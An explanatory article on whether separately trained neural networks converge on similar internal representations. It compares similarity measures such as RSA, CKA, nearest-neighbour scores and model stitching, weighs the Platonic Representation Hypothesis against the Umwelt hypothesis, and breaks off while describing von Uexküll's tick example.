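# Do learned representations converge on one model of the world? The universal representation hypothesis and the Umwelt alternative

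## What a representation is and how two of them are compared

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. It turns each input into long lists of numbers, which it uses to compute its answer. Researchers who compare these lists have found that separately built networks often arrange the same items in similar ways, even when the networks were trained on entirely different kinds of data. For example, if a network trained only on photographs places a photograph of a lighthouse near photographs of piers and harbours, a network trained only on text will place the lighthouse's caption near the captions of those photographs more often than expected by chance.

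*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, since photographs and sentences both derive from one world. If so, networks should agree more as they get larger and train on more varied data and tasks, whatever their design. A competing explanation, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026), proposes that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, the part of the world that it can sense, act on and treat as important. On this view, two systems agree only as far as they share such constraints, and where they differ, each may be well fitted to its own circumstances.

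Testing either explanation requires an exact definition of "similar". Several definitions exist, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks.

### Vectors, layers and units

A network consists of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A unit, or artificial neuron, computes one of the layer's outputs. For a given input, the outputs of a layer form a vector, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Mathematically, a representation is a function f that maps each input x, such as a photograph of a dog, to a point f(x) in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units (the layer's width). A network has one representation per layer, so comparing two networks requires choosing which layers to compare.

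The layout of the layers is the network's architecture. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower an error score, called the training objective. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, and the objective penalises wrong labels. In self-supervised learning, the objective comes from the data alone. A language model, for example, is trained to predict words in its training text. The objective often scores only the final output and does not explicitly constrain the layers in between. Two training runs could in principle produce equally good answers with quite different internal representations, so any similarity between those representations needs explaining.

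A modality is a kind of data or sense, such as images, text or sound. Networks of different modalities can't take the same input, so comparing them requires paired data. Huh and colleagues paired pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the picture to the vision network and the caption to the language network, and treated each pair as a single item. Every method below starts with n items and two vectors for each item, one from the first system (collected in a table X) and one from the second (collected in a table Y). Representational alignment is the degree to which the two systems arrange those items in the same way. Convergence is a rise in alignment as systems become larger or more capable, so a high alignment score for one pair of networks is not by itself evidence of convergence.

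The order of units in a network is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks therefore can't be compared by matching unit 17 of one with unit 17 of the other.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to get round this in *Convergent Learning* by matching individual units across networks. They trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly. For each unit in one network, the team then found the unit in another whose activity correlated most closely with it over the same photographs. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features therefore appeared in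 every run, while others appeared in only one.

When Li and colleagues required one-to-one pairing, many of the weaker matches became much worse. They suggest this could happen when one network uses six units for human faces and another uses five. The sixth unit is then paired with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces. Their further analysis supported this explanation by showing that groups of units in different networks covered the same small subspaces but with different axes, so comparing single units would miss that kind of agreement.

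### Comparing relations between items

The distance between two points does not depend on the axes. If one network's space is a rotated copy of another's, every coordinate may differ, but each pair of photographs is the same distance apart in both. Most measures of alignment therefore describe how the items relate to one another within each system, and then compare the two descriptions.

Neuroscientists had worked this way before it became common in machine learning, because they faced a harder version of the problem. As *Representational geometry* explains, a direct comparison of activity patterns requires a correspondence between, say, the neurons of a brain region and the units of a computational model, and finding that correspondence usually takes a separate data set. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) removes the need for it. For every pair of items i and j it takes the distance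 d(i, j) in each system, which gives two lists of n(n−1)/2 distances, and correlates the lists:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation, over all pairs i < j, of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j)

The table of distances records which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*), and such tables can be compared across models, brain regions, individuals and species. Laboratories differ in the details. *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks*, which applies the method to brain scans, measures distance as one minus the correlation of two activity patterns and compares the tables by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. With ordinary straight-line distance, RSA ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and a uniform change of scale. Changes in the pattern of distances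 anywhere in the table lower the measured similarity, even when the distances are between unrelated items. The Spearman version also ignores any stretching that leaves the order of the distances intact.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that machine-learning researchers adopted most widely. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. It replaces distances by similarities. First subtract from each unit its average over all items, so that the cloud of points sits around zero. Then let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the vectors for items i and j in the first system, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the second. The score is

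CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Linear CKA, the form given here, runs from 0 to 1 and, like RSA, stays the same under rotation, reflection, reordering of units and uniform rescaling. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions it coincides with a version of RSA that first corrects the distance tables using a step called whitening.

CKA is distinctive in giving far more weight to agreement along directions of high variance. Break each cloud of points into its independent directions of variation, and call the variances along them λ₁, λ₂, … in the first system and μ₁, μ₂, … in the second. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA's numerator equals the sum of λᵢμⱼ times the squared overlap between direction i and direction j. If each system has one direction with ten times the variance of another, agreement on the large direction counts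 a hundred times as much as agreement on the small one. They also found that two networks trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, shared a subspace of about ten dimensions out of 64 in their last hidden layer, roughly one per class. Two networks can therefore get a high CKA score because they separate the same broad categories, even if they differ in all finer distinctions.

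Kornblith and colleagues argue against measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, which include stretches along one direction as well as rotations. A later layer can undo any such map, so these maps seem to make no difference to what the network can compute. But gradient descent is sensitive to scale and learns the large directions first, so the sizes carry information. There is also a theorem that if the layer is at least as wide as the number of items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent, every measure of this kind gives the same score to every such representation. For example, some invertible linear map carries any five independent vectors onto any other five in the same space, so the measure can't distinguish one arrangement of five items from another.

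They tested this on ten networks of identical design. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, fitted linear regression 45.4 per cent, and methods based on canonical correlation, which ignore all or most invertible linear maps, at most 15.1 per cent. This is a good argument for CKA in that setting, but a limited one, because all the measures passed the same test on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The test also relies on the assumption that corresponding layers should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks of identical design but offers little guidance on comparing networks of different designs.

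### Neighbours instead of distances

Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of one modality. They then turned to a measure that looks only at each item's surroundings. Let N_X(i) be the k items nearest to item i in the first system and N_Y(i) the k nearest in the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

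score(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Their reason was that CKA is too strict. It compares every pair of items, and it may not matter whether two networks agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates. That is a fair argument, although a measure that replaces another after a disappointing first result deserves some extra scrutiny. The choice also affects what a high score means. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the neighbour score depends only on which items count as neighbours, whereas CKA and RSA depend on numerical relations between the items. Even a large distortion of the space leaves the neighbour score unchanged if each item keeps the same k neighbours, in any order. But a tiny shift can lower the score if it moves one item just outside the set and lets another in.

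An example with five items on a line shows how much the measures can differ. The example uses k = 1, and three models place the items p, q, r, s and t as follows.

| | p | q | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, position | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Model A, nearest neighbour | q | p | q | r | s |
| Model B, position | 0 | 1 | 9 | 49 | 144 |
| Model B, nearest neighbour | q | p | q | r | s |
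| Model C, position | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Model C, nearest neighbour | t | r | q | r | p |

Every point has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so their score is 1. But B's positions are the squares of A's, so the distances are very different. The gap between s and t is five times the gap between p and q in model A and ninety-five times in model B. CKA and RSA (with ordinary correlation) both fall to 0.93 because of this mismatch. They are still high because t lies far out in both models and dominates both calculations.

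Only two of the five items, r and s, have the same neighbours in models A and C, so the neighbour score is 0.4. CKA and RSA are both near zero, at 0.001 and −0.10, because of a single item, t. Model C keeps q, r and s in order but moves t from the far end of the line to a place beside p. Without t, CKA rises to 0.67. One displaced outlier can sharply lower a score that covers all pairs, whereas the neighbour score drops only for items whose own neighbours have changed.

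Even unrelated arrangements share some neighbours by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that the expected score for unrelated arrangements is k/(n−1), as long as no two distances tie. For five items and k = 1 that is 0.25, or 1.25 matches on average. A and C have two matches, so their score of 0.4 is not evidence that they are related. For a fixed k, the expected score falls as the sample grows, so small scores can be meaningful in large samples. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 picture–caption pairs, which gives an expected score of about 0.01. They also tried every pair of layers and kept the best result, and Gröger and colleagues show that wide layers and searches through many layers can inflate alignment scores.

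### Fitted mappings

A different approach gives up on comparing arrangements and asks whether one representation can predict the other. In fitted linear regression, the researcher looks for the table of weights B that turns the vectors of the second system into the best estimate of the first, and reports the share of the variance that the estimate captures:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Linear regression is the usual way to compare a network with brain recordings, with the network's activations (Y) used to predict the recordings (X). Kornblith and colleagues note that the score stays the same under any invertible linear change to Y, but that such a change to X can alter it. A feature that accounts for a thousandth of the variance in Y can be as useful to the fit as one that accounts for half, because the regression weights can amplify it. The score falls only for variation in X that no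 linear combination of Y's features can reproduce.

A more flexible mapping makes a high score easier to get. Models A and C had almost nothing in common, but a polynomial of degree four, which has five adjustable coefficients, can pass through any five points. It therefore converts A's positions into C's without error, and the two models look identical. A sixth item shows that the match is spurious. If A places it at 15, the fitted curve puts it at about −88 in C, where the other five items lie between 0 and 7.5. A linear map gives the same perfect but uninformative fit once the predicting layer has as many independent dimensions as there are items.

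Researchers therefore test a fitted mapping on items they held back from the fitting, which exposes a mapping that has only memorised its items. But a mapping that passes this test can still pick out and amplify whatever the two systems share and discard the rest. Two networks may differ greatly in how prominently they represent an object's shape and texture, yet both will predict a shape-sensitive brain region well if both contain the shape information somewhere. Bosch and colleagues raise this as a problem for comparing networks with brains, because models with drastically different architectures and training now match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping from model to brain is flexible. A good fit on new items shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but the fit alone is weak evidence that the two systems organise it alike.

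### Stitching networks together

Model stitching also fits a mapping, but the mapping is evaluated by how well a network performs with it. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. Researchers cut two trained networks at some layer, join the lower part of one to the upper part of the other through a simple new layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network performs its task as well as the network that supplied the upper part, the two lower parts are interchangeable for that task.

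Lenc and Vedaldi took the upper part of each hybrid from AlexNet, an influential image classifier with an error rate of 43 per cent on ImageNet. Without a stitching layer, the hybrids failed on more than 99 per cent of the pictures, for the same reason that unit-by-unit comparison fails. With a stitching layer, the first layer of a second network trained on the same pictures could replace AlexNet's without raising the error. Replacing all five convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, raised the error to 50 per cent. The first layer of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, worked equally well, but replacing all five layers with that network's raised the error to 65 per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic image codes and that later ones are more specific to the task. Even the worst stitched hybrid did far better than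 chance, so the later layers also had something in common.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a measure. Let r be the borrowed lower part, A the network that supplies the upper part, s the stitching layer and "loss" the error on the task. Then

stitching penalty = min_s loss(upper part of A ∘ s ∘ r) − loss(A)

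where ∘ means that the output of the right-hand part feeds into the left-hand part. The stitching layer has to stay simple, for the reason that the polynomial illustrates. A powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any lower part look good. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained, random network to a trained one and found a high penalty, above all at later layers. When they allowed the whole upper part to retrain instead, the outcome could fail to tell a trained lower part from a random one.

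Stitching ignores any information that the upper part of the network does not use. Adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA even though the useful information is unchanged, whereas a stitching layer sets the noise to zero. Stitching can also detect changes that CKA misses. Shuffling all the pixel positions in a layer is a kind of rotation, so CKA cannot detect it, but it destroys the spatial layout on which the next layers depend. The stitching layer in these experiments works on each position separately and cannot repair the damage, so the penalty rises. Unlike CKA, RSA and the neighbour score, stitching can give different results in each direction, since network A may do better with B's lower layers while B does worse with A's. The penalty is also easy to interpret, since 3 per cent means 3 per cent more errors. However, a low penalty shows only that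 two representations are compatible for the task tested, and they may not be alike.

Two networks can be highly compatible even when their representations are not very similar. Bansal and colleagues compared a supervised network with a self-supervised one of the same architecture, both trained on CIFAR-10. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and the low values suggest a serious difference, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 per cent. These results are consistent because the two networks arrange the pictures somewhat differently, but the supervised network's upper layers can work with either arrangement after a simple adjustment.

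Bansal and colleagues used their experiments to test two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own internals, incompatible with all others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representation. If the second scenario is right, good networks should be stitchable however they were trained, and lower layers from a better network should improve a weaker one. Both predictions largely held. For example, stitching in lower layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects was as useful for naming all ten classes as the first half of a network trained to name them, though its later layers were less useful. All these experiments concerned vision, and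 nearly all joined networks of similar design, so they don't show how well more dissimilar networks would stitch together.

Huh and colleagues accept this scenario and add that the common representation is a statistical model of the underlying reality. Bosch and colleagues object to the idea that whatever networks do not share is error or noise. They expect partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations, and hold that the unshared ones may be just as well adapted.

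## The argument that capable systems converge on one representation

Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis is that neural networks' representations are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever the networks' objectives and whatever kind of data they learn from. They mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that produce the data, which is how likely each combination of events is. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more and more of the reality that produces the data.

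This statement makes three claims that need different evidence: separately trained networks are already aligned, their alignment grows with capability, and this growth leads towards a model of reality. Each could be true without the next. Networks of every size might share the same edge detectors in their first layers, which would give alignment without growth. Alignment might also grow because companies train ever larger networks on the same web pages, but the networks would then be approaching a shared model of those pages, including their errors. Alignment scores provide direct evidence about the first two claims. The third rests mostly on theory, and whether agreement between networks can show that their model is true is a separate question.

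"Reality" also need not mean the physical world in this argument. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be the state of the world at some moment or any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning.

Their explanation of the growth starts with training, which looks for a function with low error on the data among those the architecture can compute, often with a penalty for complexity. They think the tasks and data, the range of available functions, and the preference for simple functions each push models towards convergence.

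### Many tasks leave fewer solutions

Every training example and every task constrains which representations the network can use. Many representations that work for ten tasks fail when ninety more are added, so the set of adequate representations shrinks as tasks accumulate. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They add that common self-supervised objectives already amount to many tasks. Predicting the next word, for example, can require knowledge of grammar, geography or arithmetic, depending on the sentence.

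The idea comes from neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021) called it the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, and used it to explain why networks trained only to label photographs can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but most of them cannot sort real photographs into a thousand classes. Cao and Yamins argue that those that can are more likely to resemble the visual system of a primate, which has to recognise objects under similarly difficult conditions.

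Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, and it is one as a statement about the number of solutions. But convergence requires the remaining solutions to be alike, and they can be few without being alike. For example, of all the numbers from −10 to 10, only −10 and 10 have a square of 100, and they are the two farthest apart.

Under this principle, Cao and Yamins expect two systems to reach similar solutions to the extent that they do the same tasks with the same resources, and different solutions where tasks and resources differ. They don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they accept that a structure may be widespread in nature through accidents of evolutionary history. Read this way, the principle fits the Umwelt hypothesis as well as the Platonic one. It supports universality only with the further premise that increasingly general systems end up with nearly the same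 tasks.

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that enough tasks force a particular representation in one idealised setting. The hidden state of the world is a point x* with D coordinates. At each step the network receives x* plus random noise, scrambled by a fixed non-linear function that never sends two different points to the same place. The network has to answer N yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a flat boundary x* lies on.

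Suppose that the network answers optimally, so that it outputs the correct probability of each "yes". A point near a boundary gives a probability near one half, because noise could easily have carried it across, and a distant point gives a probability near 0 or 1. Each probability therefore reveals a distance. Let boundary i consist of the points where cᵢ·x = bᵢ, with cᵢ a vector of length 1. With noise of size σ and t observations,

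cᵢ·μ − bᵢ = (σ/√t) · Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

where μ is the best estimate of x*, pᵢ is the network's answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. If σ/√t is 0.1, an answer of 84 per cent puts the estimate 0.1 beyond the boundary. The distances to D boundaries that face in independent directions fix the point. Any network that answers optimally must therefore encode μ in its internal state, whatever its architecture, and with the usual S-shaped output functions a linear readout approximately recovers it. The proof needs the noise, since without it every correct probability is 0 or 1 and the distances are lost.

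Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on such problems, and the results matched the theorem's predictions. In a two-dimensional world, they fitted a linear readout of x* on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96 per cent of the variance there, compared with 97 per cent when fitted on the whole plane. In worlds with more dimensions, readouts were poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many tasks as dimensions.

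They conclude that task diversity may drive Platonic convergence. The theorem supports this for systems whose tasks depend on the same D coordinates and together cover all of them. A system need not represent a coordinate that none of its tasks depends on, so two systems with different tasks can both be optimal while representing different parts of the world. The theorem also guarantees only that the internal state contains μ. The state may contain much else, so two optimal networks could still get a low CKA score.

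### Larger networks come closer to the optimum

Suppose a learning problem has one best representation. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may fall short in different ways. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation and therefore to each other. Huh and colleagues call this the capacity hypothesis. It applies to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima. They cite earlier findings in support, which showed that larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 are more aligned with each other than smaller ones are.

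The argument is weakest in assuming a single best representation, since training seldom determines how a network computes its outputs. Huh and colleagues recognise this when they ask what would stop a network with a billion weights from detecting dogs in its own needlessly complicated way. Extra capacity makes it possible for a network to reach the optimum, but it also gives the network more ways to compute the same outputs.

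Cao and Yamins suggest nearly the opposite, that modellers who want a task to constrain the solution should use networks just large enough to solve it. Both positions can be right if hard tasks use up the extra capacity, or if something in the training process leads large networks to the same solution.

### Networks favour simple solutions

Huh and colleagues think that a bias towards simplicity steers networks towards the same representation. They propose that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data and that this bias strengthens with size, leaving large networks with a smaller range of solutions. Engineers introduce part of the bias deliberately, for example through weight decay, which penalises large weights. Part of it appears without any such penalty, and Huh and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental studies of this effect. Simplicity also supports their claim that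 networks converge on a model of the world, because if the laws of nature are simple, a simple fit to enough data may also describe the world well.

However, what counts as simple depends on the system. A pattern that is easy to compute in an architecture designed for images may be awkward in one designed for text, so the two can have different simplest solutions. The simplest fit to a data set can also misrepresent the world that produced it. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, green is an easier cue than the shape of the animal. Photographs of cows on beaches would remove that shortcut, so the argument from simplicity also depends on varied training data.

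Two networks can also learn the same simple function without forming similar representations. One network might add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. Both methods are equally simple and compute the same function, but they produce different intermediate results, which are what the Platonic hypothesis is about.

### A world in which convergence is exact

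Even if all these pressures make networks converge, they don't determine what the networks converge on. Huh and colleagues derive an endpoint in an idealised world and present it as one candidate among several.

In this argument, the world is a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown distribution. A camera or a language turns each event into an observation. This mapping is bijective, meaning each observation corresponds to exactly one event and no information is lost. Two observations co-occur if they fall within a set window of time. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of observations a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be their overall frequencies.

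The network is a contrastive learner, which trains by telling genuine pairs from random ones. A share q of the pairs it receives really co-occurred, and the rest combine two observations drawn independently. It assigns each observation a vector f(a) and uses the dot product f(a)·f(b) as its estimate of the log odds that a pair is genuine. By Bayes' rule, the correct log odds are

log [ q·P(a, b) / ((1 − q)·P(a)·P(b)) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ q / (1 − q) ]

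Here PMI(a, b), the pointwise mutual information, is the natural logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)). It is positive if a and b co-occur more often than independent observations would, zero if they co-occur exactly as often, and negative if they do so less often. The last term is the same for all pairs, so call it c. If the learner reaches the lowest possible error and its vectors can fit the whole table of values, then

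f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

A second common form of contrastive training, in which the learner picks the true partner from a group in which the others are random, leads to the same equation.

If pictures and words each correspond one-to-one with events (a bijection), two pictures co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching words. The PMI is therefore the same for pictures, words and events. A learner trained only on pictures and another trained only on words learn the same table of dot products, known as a kernel, apart from the constant. Adding a constant to every dot product doesn't change the distances between the vectors, so the two learners would have identical geometry and perfect scores on RSA, CKA and the neighbour measure.

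For example, a world might have four equally frequent events: sun, beach, snow and ski. Each event has a co-occurrence probability of 0.10 with itself and with its partner (sun with beach, snow with ski), and 0.025 with each of the other two. Independent events would co-occur with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

| Pair | Co-occurrence | PMI | PMI + 0.223 | Product of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
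| sun with sun, or with beach | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.693 | 0.833 × 0.833 |
| sun with snow, or with ski | 0.025 | −0.92 | −0.693 | 0.833 × (−0.833) |

If the learner receives five genuine pairs for every four random ones, the constant c is log(5/4), or 0.223. One number per event then reproduces the whole table, with +0.833 for sun and beach and −0.833 for snow and ski. Both learners would reach this arrangement or an equivalent one, such as its mirror image.

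An exact solution doesn't always exist. With c = 0, every vector in this example would need a squared length of 0.47, and two such vectors can't have a dot product of −0.92. Huh and colleagues prove that some constant works under a condition they admit is somewhat strict, but they expect that convergence doesn't require an exact fit.

Suppose next that the language has a single word for beach and snow. The word makes up half of all observations and co-occurs with "sun" with probability 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125. This equals the probability under independence, 0.5 × 0.25, so the PMI is 0. The word's PMI with "ski" and with itself is also 0. In pictures, the sun still has a PMI of 0.47 with the beach and −0.92 with snow, so the two learners no longer share a kernel. The picture learner places beach and snow at opposite ends of the line, while the word learner places them at the same point. Only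 the PMI between sun and ski stays the same, at −0.92.

No constant lets the word learner fit even its own table. The vectors for "sun" and "ski", measured from the vector of the shared word, would each need a squared length of 0.47, and their dot product would need to be −0.92, which is the same impossible combination as before.

Huh and colleagues state that their derivation strictly holds only for bijective observations, but real senses and languages often merge and omit things. Touch conveys shape but not colour. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which networks converge if their inputs carry enough information and the networks have enough capacity. Otherwise, the information the inputs share and each network's capacity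 limit how closely the networks can align. In the four-event world, pictures carry 2 bits per event and the language with the shared word carries 1.5.

The weaker version is more plausible but harder to tell apart from the Umwelt hypothesis, because the constraints in that hypothesis include differences in what systems can sense.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise four further objections to the PMI explanation. PMI may differ between data sets and modalities, since people don't write about things in the same proportions as cameras record them. The vectors in practical networks have at most about 4,096 coordinates, while the PMI table covers billions of data points, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that so few coordinates could reproduce it. Many contrastive models also learn a factor that rescales the dot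 products, which changes the optimal solution. Finally, the derivation's implications are unclear for language models and other networks that aren't trained contrastively.

The last objection matters most for the hypothesis as a whole, because Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models that learn by predicting text. They cite other work suggesting that predictive training also captures co-occurrence. They also found that colours have roughly the same layout in human perception, in the co-occurrence of pixels and in two language models, one of them predictive. This result is encouraging, but colour is an unusually favourable case because it has few dimensions and a standard vocabulary.

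### When similar outputs imply similar representations

Another branch of theory covers when a network's outputs determine its representations, without reference to reality. A representation is identifiable if any two networks with the same outputs must have the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Vafidis and colleagues summarise a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues as showing that the representations of models trained on the same distribution must be linear transformations of each other.

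The reasoning can be sketched for a network that scores each possible answer y to an input x by the dot product f(x)·g(y) and converts the scores into probabilities. The log odds between y and some reference answer y₀ are then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second network, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension, assigns the same probabilities, then for every x and y

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

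If there are enough different answers for the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to span the space, solving these equations for f(x) gives a fixed matrix times f′(x).

This gives the Platonic hypothesis only limited support. It applies only if both networks receive the same inputs and produce exactly the same output probabilities, and even then the linear transformation between their representations may stretch some directions so much that CKA is low. Two networks with nearly equal outputs can also have representations that differ widely in some directions. If the answer vectors differ by only a thousandth of a unit along a direction, moving f(x) one unit along it changes the log odds by just 0.001.

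The sketch also concerns only the last layer. For earlier layers, *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the contravariance principle into theorems. Its main argument uses ReLU, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its graph has a kink at zero. Suppose two networks' activations differ only by a linear map, both before and after ReLU is applied. No linear map can remove a kink that affects the next layer, so the kinks must be in the same places in both networks. Each kink belongs to a single unit, so the individual units must match too, apart from their scale.

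The harder the task, the more of a layer's units must have a match. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer can use to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700 of them, at least 70 per cent of the units must have a match. Another theorem requires only that the last layers match up to a linear map. Its proof works backwards layer by layer to show that the earlier ones match as well.

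The backward theorem assumes that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units. It also excludes certain combinations of weights. These have probability zero if weights are spread evenly over all possibilities, but Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training doesn't spread them evenly. In the version for imperfect matches, the error can grow at each layer by a factor they haven't calculated. If the factor were 2 at every layer, a mismatch in the last layer could become 32 times as large five layers further back.

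It is unknown whether actual networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that many probably use a substantial share of their units, because language models' error keeps falling as the models get larger. They suggest tests such as removing units and retraining narrower networks. Even perfectly matched units don't guarantee high RSA or CKA scores, because the distances between items can be very different if one network contains a hundred copies of a unit and the other contains one.

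All these theorems concern two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns networks trained on different tasks and data. Yamins and Nayebi draw this distinction and describe the Platonic hypothesis as "mostly empirically justified for now".

Ziyin and Chuang make a stronger claim in *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2025), but only for deep linear networks, a much simpler kind with no non-linear step between layers. According to Bangachev and colleagues, the proof shows that every layer ends up with the same features, apart from rotation and scale, because of a bias in gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights. Bangachev and colleagues object that such a network is equivalent to a single layer, so the proof can't capture what depth adds in practice. If the training method can produce agreement by itself, agreement is also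 weaker evidence that networks have found a model of the world.

Bangachev and colleagues look for the source of alignment in the items. They propose that a network represents an item x as

f(x) = A · (z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + noise

The list z(x) uses ones and zeros to record which attributes the item has, such as "animal" or "outdoors". The list m(x) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions in which the network encodes the attributes. The strengths, directions and noise vary between networks, but z(x) is the same for all of them.

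Bangachev and colleagues assume that each item has few attributes, the directions are nearly perpendicular, the strengths stay within fixed limits and the noise is small. The dot product of two items then depends mainly on how many attributes they share. If every item has four equally strong attributes, two items that share three have a dot product of about 0.75. They prove that a large enough overlap in attributes guarantees a high dot product, and that a high dot product requires some overlap. Good networks should therefore agree on each item's close neighbours even if their overall geometry differs. This would explain why Huh and colleagues found a clearer trend with the neighbour score than with CKA.

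To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues re-expressed every vector in 30 sets of representations as a combination of a few features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their input from a small number of active units. When they compared ten neighbours per item, these features were usually better aligned than the original vectors, especially across modalities. Alignment fell when they compared a hundred neighbours, which fits the view that the agreement is local. Alignment was also higher for common words than for rare ones, as expected if networks learn rare words from too few examples. The models were small by current standards, with at most four billion parameters.

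These experiments support the idea that networks share some sparse structure. But the model assumes that all networks register the same attributes, which contradicts the Umwelt hypothesis.

### Systems that may not converge

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks. A program that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. For such narrow purposes, a shortcut unconnected to reality can be more efficient. Huh and colleagues expect shortcuts to matter more if energy or computing power limits further growth. They also haven't seen the same degree of convergence in every field. Robotics, for example, still lacks a standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because expensive and slow hardware limits the amount and variety of training data.

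Huh and colleagues also caution that researchers often aim, openly or not, for systems that reason and perform as humans do, and favour designs that run well on the available chips. Both habits could make networks more alike even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible. To show that tasks, size and simplicity cause convergence, researchers would have to separate the effects of these factors from those of their own shared preferences. The alignment found so far is also modest. The highest score between language and vision models in the 2024 comparison was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

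## The Umwelt hypothesis: representations fitted to what a system senses, does and needs

The Umwelt hypothesis takes its central term from Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-born biologist who developed the idea in *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* ("Environment and Inner World of Animals", 1909) and in later books. *Umwelt* ordinarily means "environment" in German, but von Uexküll used it for the world as it exists for a particular animal, and he thought every animal has its own. In April 2026, Bosch and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks.

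### The tick and its three signals

Von Uexküll's best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934, English translation 2010), is the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig and waits for a mammal to pass. She has no eyes and cannot hear, but her light-sensitive skin guides her up the twig. The smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, makes her let go. If she lands on fur, the touch of the hairs makes her run about until she finds a bare patch, where the warmth makes her bore into the skin and drink. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. In experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature.

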